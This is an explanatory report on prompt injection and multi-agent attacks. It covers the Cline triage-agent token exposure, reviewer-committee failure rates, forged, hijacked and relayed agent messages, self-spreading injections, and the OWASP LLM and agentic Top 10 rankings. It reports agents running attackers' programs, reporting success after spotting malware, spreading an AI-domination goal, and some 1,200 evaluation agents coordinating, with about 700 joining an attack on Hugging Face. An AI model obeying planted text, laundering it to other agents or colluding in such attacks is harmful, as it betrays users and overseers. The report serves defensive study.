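Software projects use agents to triage issues, which means reading each new report and deciding what to do with it. Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, set up a triage agent on GitHub on 21 December 2025, using Anthropic's Claude. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and that the agent could run commands while analysing it.

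The triage agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. It also shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up repeated jobs, with the program that built Cline's nightly releases. That program had the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An outsider who hijacked the agent could therefore get those credentials by tampering with the cache.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but while replacing credentials it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed publishing token active. On 17 February someone used that token to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub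 Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which is not necessarily the number of machines. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data.

Cline's account explains how an injection could have exposed the token, but not how the token was stolen. The AI Incident Database likewise says only that the unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent.

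Cline abandoned AI triage and decided that any future automation would have read-only access and be unable to run commands. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and gave up long-lived publishing tokens. These changes limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but they would not stop someone who files an issue from persuading a read-only agent to close a valid security report. Eight of the 43 attacks in the GitHub survey described earlier targeted this kind of verdict. An agent's verdict may be its most dangerous power when its approval is enough to add code to a product.

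### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious remedy is to ask a second model and accept the work only if both approve. Suppose an attack fools each reviewer with probability *p*. The probability that it fools both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If *p* is 20%, the attack fools both reviewers 4% of the time when *ρ* is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. In the last case the second reviewer adds nothing. Since both read the same attacker's text, independence is a lot to assume.

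A larger committee that decides by majority can also be easier to fool than a single judge. If an attack fools each of seven independent judges 60% of the time, it wins a majority about 71% of the time. The committee does help against weaker attacks, since one that fools each judge 30% of the time wins a majority only about 13% of the time.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) provides the best evidence for committees. Its strongest attack succeeded 26.8% of the time against committees of five models with different architectures and 19.3% against committees of seven. Committees of models with the same architecture were significantly weaker. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that an attack of the same type succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against single models. But it also found that attacks transferred between open models in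 50.5% to 62.6% of cases, so a second open model would stop only about half of the attacks that had fooled the first.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if the models come from one company or are highly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. These results count against assuming that models' errors are independent, though they don't show that the models would fall for the same injection.

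Reviewer models that disagree on clean documents can still fail together under attack. The four models in the medical study agreed only slightly more than chance before the attack. Hidden text then reversed DeepSeek-V3's verdicts in 100% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 98%, so a panel of those two would have failed almost every time.

Pairing a weak reviewer with a resistant one works better. If both must approve, the attack can't succeed more often than it does against the resistant reviewer. But the resistant reviewer alone would provide most of that protection, and if the two scores were averaged, the weak reviewer's inflated score would raise the result.

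The second reviewer could instead read the manuscript in a different form. Lin proposes comparing the text that software extracts from a manuscript with the text it recognises in an image of the page. A mismatch would reveal words that a human reader can't see. This makes the second reading more independent, but only for hidden text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) raised scores by rewording the visible abstract, without changing the science or knowing which model would review it. The average gain was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of about a dollar per paper. The abstracts contained no hidden instructions, and the changes were hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

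## Instructions carried in messages between agents

A reviewing agent's verdict often goes straight to another agent, which decides what happens next. The second agent usually doesn't see the manuscript, bug report or email behind the verdict, so it can't tell whether planted text influenced it. Other messages between agents, such as summaries, requests for help and reports that a job is finished, have the same weakness.

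### Forged, hijacked and relayed messages

Accounts of these attacks often run three different events together.

A forged message comes from someone other than the agent it names. For example, an outsider might send requests from a program that poses as the supplier's ordering agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) calls this agent spoofing and lists false task instructions among its uses.

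A message from a hijacked agent does come from the agent it names, but text planted by an attacker has taken control of that agent. The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the hijacked agent passes on the attacker's instructions through its normal interface.

An agent can relay an attacker's message without obeying it. If the agent is asked to summarise a document that contains the attacker's claim or request, it includes that claim or request in the summary, and the next agent acts on it.

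| Message | Does it come from the agent it names? | Is that agent working for the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | No | No |
| Hijacked | Yes | Yes |
| Relayed | Yes | No |

Authentication can expose only forged messages, because hijacked and relayed messages really do come from the agents they name. The latter two can be identical word for word, and only a record of the sender's work would show which kind a message was. The receiving agent faces the same problem either way, but the difference matters to the developer, because a model that resists planted instructions perfectly could still repeat them in an honest summary.

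An impostor also has to attract requests. In A2A, agents publish cards that describe what they offer, and a model may choose among them. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro flight-booking tasks and two competing cards. The models picked the card with the more positive description about 98% of the time. The other card's description was negative, which no real company would write about its own agent. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models still picked the more positive one 84% of the time.

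ServiceNow sells software for managing a company's internal requests and records, and its Now Assist agents can discover and call on one another. In a case made public in November 2025, the security company AppOmni found that an attacker could get a harmless-looking agent to recruit more powerful ones, which then changed records and emailed the contents of other records to outside addresses. Aaron Costello, who discovered this, told The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. AppOmni has an interest in raising the alarm because it sells a product that monitors such agents, but the settings were real and customers could change them.

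### How a planted document loses its origin

Suppose a company splits the mail assistant's work among three agents. A retrieval agent reads files but can't send anything, an acting agent sends mail but reads no outside files, and an orchestrator directs both. The user asks for a reply to the supplier about renewing a contract. An outsider has shared a document with a planted passage claiming that a copy of the contract has to go to a certain outside address.

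| Agent | What it receives | Where the text appears to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | The whole document, including the planted passage | A file that an outsider shared |
| Orchestrator | A summary that lists the copy among the steps for renewal | The company's own retrieval agent |
| Acting agent | A task: send the contract to this address | The orchestrator |

The retrieval agent has the best chance of detecting a problem because it has the file's name, its owner and the odd passage in context, but its summary leaves these out. The orchestrator finds the claim among several true statements about the renewal and turns it into a task. The acting agent receives neither the document nor the user's request, so it can't judge whether sending the contract serves that request.

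The messages in this arrangement bring together Willison's three conditions for data theft, even though the conditions are spread over separate agents and no single agent both reads outsiders' text and sends mail. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe this as laundering, because the attacker's request comes to look like the trusted output of a trusted agent. Warnings can also get lost in messages between agents. In several of their experiments, a coding agent recognised a program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the program.

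According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation that has rigorously vetted its own agents may still receive a request from another organisation's agent that exploits agents' default trust in upstream output.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how much information a summary loses. They had agents answer questions about invented facts from a store of files that mixed forged records with genuine ones. Most of the forgeries had two warning signs. They were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the cheaper reader. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra filled the same roles. The table shows how many of 180 questions ended in the attacker's false answer.

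| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model works alone | Cheaper model reads and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 |
| Claude Code, false correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 |
| Codex, false correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 |

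With the five forged documents, Opus pointed out the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus gave the false answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report included the warning and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't. This is consistent with the missing warning causing the error, but with the false expert note, leaving out the warning made no clear difference.

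Delegation did little harm when the reader was as capable as the orchestrator. Opus reporting to Opus produced no false answers in 180 runs with either the expert note or the five documents. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the stronger model caught some of the errors. With the five documents, the pair of models failed 75 times and Haiku alone failed 136 times. The last row shows that the orchestrators were not safe against every forgery even when they worked alone.

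In a smaller test of 40 questions, requiring the reader to quote the original record cut false answers from 15 to 3, and telling the verifier that the store might be unreliable cut them to 1. The test was too small to show which change works better.

### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

The early studies used models that developers have since replaced, but their designs still influence research. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested an injection that copies itself. The planted text gets each agent to repeat it in its output, so the next agent receives it too. They ran it on chains of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents doing ordinary tasks with email, PDF files and web pages.

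Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the conversation history. In that setup, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying injections spread further, though their success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history. GPT-4o followed the injected instructions less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did more damage when it followed them because it carried them out more accurately.

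Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of agents that met in random pairs. The injection reached all 50 residents in about 11 rounds when it also manipulated the importance scores that decided which memories an agent recalled. Without that manipulation, the injection soon died out.

Triedman and colleagues targeted the orchestrator's choice of what to do next. They planted text made to look like a report on the state of the task, such as an error message. An orchestrator is supposed to respond to errors by trying something else, and the planted text led it to run the attacker's program. They tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. Malicious web pages caused the systems to run the attacker's program in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over models. GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user asked directly, but systems built on it did so in 58%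 to 90% of the web-page attempts.

Triedman and colleagues' attack is indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, but they call it a different kind of attack because standard injections succeeded at most 1% of the time in the same systems. The comparison favours their attack, which they built for these systems, while the three standard templates came from earlier work. The paper's averages also need care, because it gives 58% for one configuration where the four models' rates average about 77%.

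The most quoted result comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which reported that models that refuse a request from a user will accept it from another agent. The researchers tried to get 18 models to install malicious software on a test machine. Seventeen did so at least once when the user asked, 15 when the request was hidden in a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

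The contrast is much weaker than it sounds. A model counted as vulnerable after one successful attack in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how often each route works. Only Llama 4 resisted the user every time. Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the document, so the claim that models place special trust in peers rests on three models.

The peer test also changed the receiving agent's role and the text it received, not only the sender. The agent's only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions, and it got the command without the persuasive text that surrounded it on the other two routes. A model might accept the command because it trusts agents, because its role is to execute commands, or because the signs of manipulation are gone. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. All three could apply in a real system, but they need different fixes.

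### Two studies with different answers

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to cover every route into a system of six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 attack vectors and wrote 50 attack texts for each. An attack succeeded if the target did something outside its permitted role. The first column of results is for agents with only written safety instructions, and the second adds the paper's four defences: message signing, filters on text entering and leaving each agent, tool permissions limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication.

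| Route | Vectors | Written instructions only | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

Paul and Nandy tested each vector on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest of the three success rates, not the average. A vector that worked 36% of the time on one model and 5% on the others would appear as 36%. Picking the highest would inflate the result even if the models were equally vulnerable. With a true rate of 30% and 50 independent attempts per model, the measured rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of the three would average about 35%.

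The success rate for messages also depends on whether it includes the step of compromising the sender. The most successful message vector worked 36% of the time, but its sender is an agent that the attacker has already compromised. If the attacker first had to hijack that agent with a poisoned document, which worked 48% of the time, both steps would succeed about 17% of the time (0.48 × 0.36), assuming they are independent.

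The figures for the defended system also have problems. Weighted by the number of vectors, the four categories average 3.2%, not the stated 4.2%. Paul and Nandy credit signing alone with cutting message attacks from 31% to 2.8%, which is hard to explain because a hijacked agent can still sign its messages validly. They used a fixed set of attack texts and acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better. They report a small delay and a 2.3% false-positive rate for the text filter, but no measure of utility.

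Qiao and colleagues got a much milder result from a group chat. Three agents running a small Llama 3 model took turns talking with a fourth participant, who supplied the injected text. One agent had orders to keep a secret. It revealed the secret in only one case, and the other two agents did not repeat it. Attempts to make the agents break other rules, such as a ban on a certain word, succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time.

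The team also used A2A to build a small hierarchy in which a root agent passed requests to specialist agents. A single attempt to extract a secret failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times per run worked in three of five. Another attempt, aimed at a settings file, succeeded in all five runs, although a plain request for the same file had worked in two of five.

The studies differ in ways that could account for much of the gap:

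- **Goal.** Paul and Nandy counted any action outside an agent's role. Qiao and colleagues' main chat test required the agent to reveal one particular secret that its instructions told it to protect.
- **Entry point.** All the injected text in Qiao and colleagues' chat and A2A tests came through the user's side of the system. Paul and Nandy also used tool results and compromised agents.
- **Models.** Paul and Nandy took the worst result from three fairly large models, while the chat used a single small one. A small model may be easier to fool, but it may also be too clumsy to complete the attack, as GPT-3.5 Turbo often was.
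- **Attack texts.** Paul and Nandy rewrote texts that failed in early rounds.

Sample size matters at least as much. Each of Qiao and colleagues' chat tests had three to five runs. An attack with a true success rate of 31% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 5 can't rule out the rate that Paul and Nandy found. Repetition doesn't require any change in the model either. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

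1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 6%, five single attempts would all fail about 73% of the time, and 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Both A2A results therefore fit an attack that works roughly once in 17 attempts. An agent that accepts unlimited requests from its peers lets an attacker make that many attempts.

### What newer models do

Recent models are much better at refusing explicit instructions. Wang and Mannby also planted one, addressed to automated readers, in their file store, and the models resisted it everywhere the team tested it. The forgeries that worked looked like ordinary records and contained false claims but no instructions, so strictly speaking they weren't prompt injections. The damage can be the same if the next agent acts on the false claim.

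A simulated test of 18 models shows the same shift. After each model answered a question correctly, Wang and Mannby gave it either a forged document or another agent's unsupported assertion that the answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer in 91% of cases after the document and never after the assertion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 100% and 0%. Older and smaller models often did the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer after 8% of the documents and 51% of the assertions. Newer models have largely stopped accepting other agents' unsupported assertions, but they have become more responsive to evidence, including false evidence.

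The label on a message still affects whether it misleads models. The same fabricated report misled them in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a subagent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a message from a peer. Models seem to give more weight to the result of their own tool call than to a peer's message, which fits poorly with the idea that they trust other agents above everyone else.

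A strong model at the end of the chain can still repeat a worker's error if it sees only the worker's report. Wang and Mannby had five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, combine results from a worker that an attacker had misled. The models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases when they saw only the report, but made no errors in 780 cases when they also received the original source. The errors are a sign of missing information more than of gullibility, because a model without the source has almost nothing to check the report against.

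*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a goal can spread between agents by open persuasion. Six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a new goal and told it to spread that goal by direct message. They counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly argued for the goal. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread more easily, and in one run a team of Haiku agents took up whale conservation instead of programming.

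The test favored the attacker, who controlled the first agent's standing instructions and had refined them over many generations. Even so, few agents adopted the goal when it had to reach them through an intermediary. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Warnings helped the reviewers of medical manuscripts described earlier far less, probably because a recommended verdict seems relevant to a reviewer's job, while a sudden interest in whales seems unrelated to programming.

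### Influence without an attacker

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This was not prompt injection, because no outsider had planted instructions for the agents, but it shows that agents can lead one another into harmful behavior without it.

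Teams can also become less careful when every member is cooperative. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the researchers designed the task so that it couldn't do both.

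Programs built by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always do worse in teams. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

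The teams' transcripts suggest diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

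Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The study tested only Claude models and included no attacker, so it doesn't measure resistance to injection. But an agent that ignores a fault outside its assignment may well ignore a suspicious request there too, so specialist agents might not check what they read even when an orchestrator relies on them to do it.

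## The two OWASP Top 10 lists and how they rank prompt injection

Many companies that run agents start with two OWASP lists when deciding which of these failures to prepare for first. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its Top 10 list of web application security risks. Its GenAI Security Project publishes a Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications and a Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

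The LLM list is in its third edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026. The agentic list came out in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits it to more than 100 contributors and a review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the agentic list still had only one edition in August 2026. The year in an edition's name can be a year later than its release. The December 2025 agentic list is labelled 2026, and the 2025 LLM list dates from November 2024.

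Both lists are awareness documents. Each entry describes a risk and suggests ways to reduce it, but according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), this is guidance with no legal force. For web software, OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard, which sets out specific controls that a tester can check one by one. The Top 10 lists have no such controls, so a vendor that advertises "OWASP Top 10 compliance" has not passed a defined test. Auditors and corporate buyers still treat the lists as a baseline, so their wording and numbering matter in practice.

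### The list for LLM applications

One entry uses the term "embedding," which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Software compares embeddings to find the stored passages most relevant to a question.

| 2026 number | Risk | Meaning | 2025 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 |
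| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs | LLM06 |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or other component from outside contains tampering or is not the genuine article | LLM03 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training data or retrieved data plants errors or hidden triggers | LLM04 |
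| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts a service, runs up its costs or lets someone copy the model | LLM10 |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | A false but credible output influences a person, a program or an agent | LLM09 |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts instructions or tool descriptions that users don't normally see | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the similarity search that selects what the model reads | LLM08 |
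| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | LLM05 |

Only the top two entries kept their numbers, so the other identifiers are ambiguous without a year. LLM06 has had three meanings in three editions: Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. If a security report based on the 2025 list says that a product passed its LLM06 tests, the testers checked what the agent was allowed to do, but someone using the 2026 list will think they checked spending limits.

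OWASP's definition of prompt injection is also wider than the attacks described so far. It includes input from legitimate users and does not require malice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The first-place ranking of LLM01:2026 therefore covers direct injection and accidents, not only indirect injection through planted files and emails.

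### The list for agents

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, three leaders of the agentic project (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) linked known incidents to six of the ten entries. The meanings below are condensed from Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| Number | Risk | Meaning | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text from an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
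| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or leaks credentials beyond their purpose | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or agent from elsewhere brings in harmful behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT |
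| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious stored content steers later work | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking their sender, integrity or meaning | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent's account convinces them | None |
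| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit database deletion |

Some names changed late. OWASP's own announcement calls ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and older slides call ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection".

### Models as components and models as actors

OWASP separates the lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, such as one that translates product descriptions for a shop's program. The agentic list covers a model that is an actor, meaning it can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. The mail assistant is an actor because it searches, saves and sends.

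The entries don't follow this distinction. Excessive Agency is on the component list, although it only applies to models that can act. The 2026 entry on prompt injection also covers injections that persist in memory or lead to real actions. Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey, who work for a company that sells agent monitoring, try in *OWASP ASI01* to separate LLM01 from ASI01 by the result. They say a hijacked model gives one bad response, while a hijacked agent goes on to call tools and delegate work. EchoLeak belongs under LLM01 by that test, because Copilot itself only wrote an answer, but OWASP uses it as the example of ASI01.

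OWASP's advice is to read both lists, and for anything that resembles the mail assistant there is no sensible alternative.

### Which entries cover which route

Applying the definitions to the routes described in earlier sections gives this map:

| Where the attacker's text arrives | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| File, email or web page | LLM01; also LLM09 if the attacker manipulates the search that retrieves it | ASI01 |
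| Result from an honest tool | LLM01 | ASI01; also ASI02 or ASI05 if the agent then misuses a tool or runs code |
| Description or result from a compromised tool | LLM01, LLM04 | ASI04, ASI01 |
| Stored memory | LLM01, LLM05; also LLM09 if the memory uses embeddings | ASI06 |
| Forged message from a peer agent | LLM01 | ASI07, ASI01 |
| Message from a hijacked peer, or one that relays planted text | LLM01; also LLM07 if the message is a false claim | ASI01, ASI08 |
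| Material that a reviewing agent judges | LLM01 for the injection, LLM07 for the false verdict | ASI01; also ASI09 if a person relies on the verdict, ASI08 if other agents do |

Messages between agents fit the lists least well. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI07 with an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description and intercepts what its peers send. Authentication can expose only forged messages like these, so a company could secure its channels completely and still pass on a request from a hijacked or relaying agent. Sotiropoulos also counts planted text in other agents' output under ASI01, where it fits more naturally, although the definition of ASI07 mentions "semantic validation", a check on a message's content, and could be read generously to include hijacked messages.

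No entry on either list specifically covers a reviewer's false verdict. Bhavsar and colleagues illustrate a goal hijack that spreads between agents with an invented case in which a law firm's agents review a contract containing text hidden by the other side's lawyers. The intake agent mislabels a clause, the compliance agent skips its detailed check because of the label, and the risk agent lowers its score. The firm then signs on bad terms. Sotiropoulos gives a similar invented case under ASI09, in which a poisoned memory entry causes an assistant to report that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance employee approves the fraud. In both cases planted text corrupts a judgement that someone else relies on, and the category depends on which stage the writer wanted to illustrate.

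Bhavsar and colleagues also describe two slower attacks, taken from OWASP's material on ASI01. In one, a series of messages that each look harmless gradually redirects an agent. In the other, a recurring prompt, such as a calendar invitation, shifts the agent's priorities a little each time it runs. A filter that examines one text at a time is poorly suited to catching either attack.

### One theft under six entries

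The overlaps are easiest to see in a single incident. In the earlier example, a planted claim passes through three agents until the last one sends a contract to an outside address. The system might also save that address in its memory for the next renewal.

| Entry | What it picks out in this case |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | A model treated an outsider's text as something to act on |
| LLM03:2026 | The acting agent could send contracts to any address without approval |
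| ASI01 | The system's goal changed from answering a supplier to sending out a contract |
| ASI06 | The saved address will affect later renewals |
| ASI07 | No agent checked whether the message it received made sense |
| ASI08 | One agent's error became the next agent's task |

An analyst could reasonably file this theft under any of six entries in the two lists. LLM01 and ASI01 describe nearly the same event at different scales. LLM03 covers the power that made the event harmful, whatever caused the model to misbehave, so it would also apply if the agent had sent the contract by mistake. ASI06 covers persistence, and ASI07 covers the missing check between agents. Adversa AI quotes OWASP as saying that ASI08 concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin".

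At least four of OWASP's six named incidents (EchoLeak, the GitHub MCP exploit, Auto-GPT and the Gemini memory attack) began when an agent read text that an outsider had planted. OWASP lists only EchoLeak under goal hijacking. It files the Auto-GPT case, in which text on a web page led an early open-source agent to run an attacker's program, under code execution. It files the GitHub case under supply chain, although GitHub's connector worked as designed. The project's leaders needed illustrations for ten different entries, so they had a reason to spread the incidents out, but anyone who used these labels to count injections would find only one of the four.

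### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that automated classifiers identified 6,639 of these records with enough detail to sort.

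The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP reasoned that one noisy year of data shouldn't outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work on these systems, but that a large gap between the vote and the data should change an entry's rank. Misinformation, which had the largest gap, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third because it ranked high in both.

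Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Whether a quarter weight should have cost it first place depends on how OWASP combined the figures. If *V* is an entry's score in the vote and *D* its score on incidents, with high scores meaning high risk, the total is

0.75 *V* + 0.25 *D*

An entry that trails another on incidents still ranks above it if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. Averaging positions, with weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for incidents, would not have produced the published order. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would have averaged at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Infosecurity Magazine reports that vote and evidence correspond closely for Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that entry was second on both, it would have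 averaged 2 and taken first place.

Prompt injection could therefore have stayed first either because OWASP used the size of each score and voters put prompt injection far ahead, or because OWASP's editors also applied their own judgement. ReversingLabs reports that the three-to-one balance determined every final position, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the entry held first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count. If ReversingLabs is right, that explanation came after the ranking and did not affect it.

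The vote also has weaknesses. Many people in the project work for companies that sell protection against these attacks, and several of the sponsors that OWASP (2026) thanks in its September announcement sell it too. They have expertise but also a commercial interest in the outcome. But OWASP did publish a result that counted against its own top entry, which it could easily have left out. Voters may also have considered severity, which a count of incidents ignores. A risk that rarely materialises can still deserve first place if the damage is great enough.

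### The "defense effect"

OWASP does not argue from severity, however. Its explanation for the missing incidents is a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes from the report, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The public count, on this view, understates a danger that well-run teams pay to hold off. The argument needs four premises:

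1. Teams put more effort into stopping prompt injection than into stopping the other risks. Equal effort would lower every count and leave the order roughly as it was.
2. The effort works, so that many attacks fail that would otherwise have succeeded.
3. Public databases record successes and leave out attacks that a defence stopped.
4. Without the defences, the count would be high enough to justify a place near the top.

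The premise about effort is plausible, since prompt injection is the oldest and best-known weakness specific to language models. But the vote measures what people worry about, so it can't establish that premise. Spending figures for each risk would be better evidence.

Evidence for the premise about effectiveness is mixed. Most of the models in the GitHub replay did not follow the planted instructions, so some real attacks probably fail. But adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, better detection can't be the main reason for a low count. Limits on what agents may do could still be the main reason, because they reduce the damage even when a model follows the attacker's instructions.

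Vulnerability databases weaken the premise about recording because they list flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry, although Microsoft said no attacker had used it. Intense work on prompt injection should lead researchers to find and report more such flaws, raising the count. It is more plausible that defenses would lower the count in the database of harms, where a prevented attack leaves nothing to record.

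There is no direct evidence for or against the premise about an undefended world. The argument is also hard to refute as it stands, because a high count would have confirmed that prompt injection is dangerous, and OWASP reads the low count as a sign of successful defence. By contrast, OWASP took the record on misinformation at face value, though wrong answers may be easier to notice and report than hijackings.

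### Three rival explanations

For actual attacks, the number that ends up in a database under "prompt injection" is the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone reports × share that the classifier files as injection

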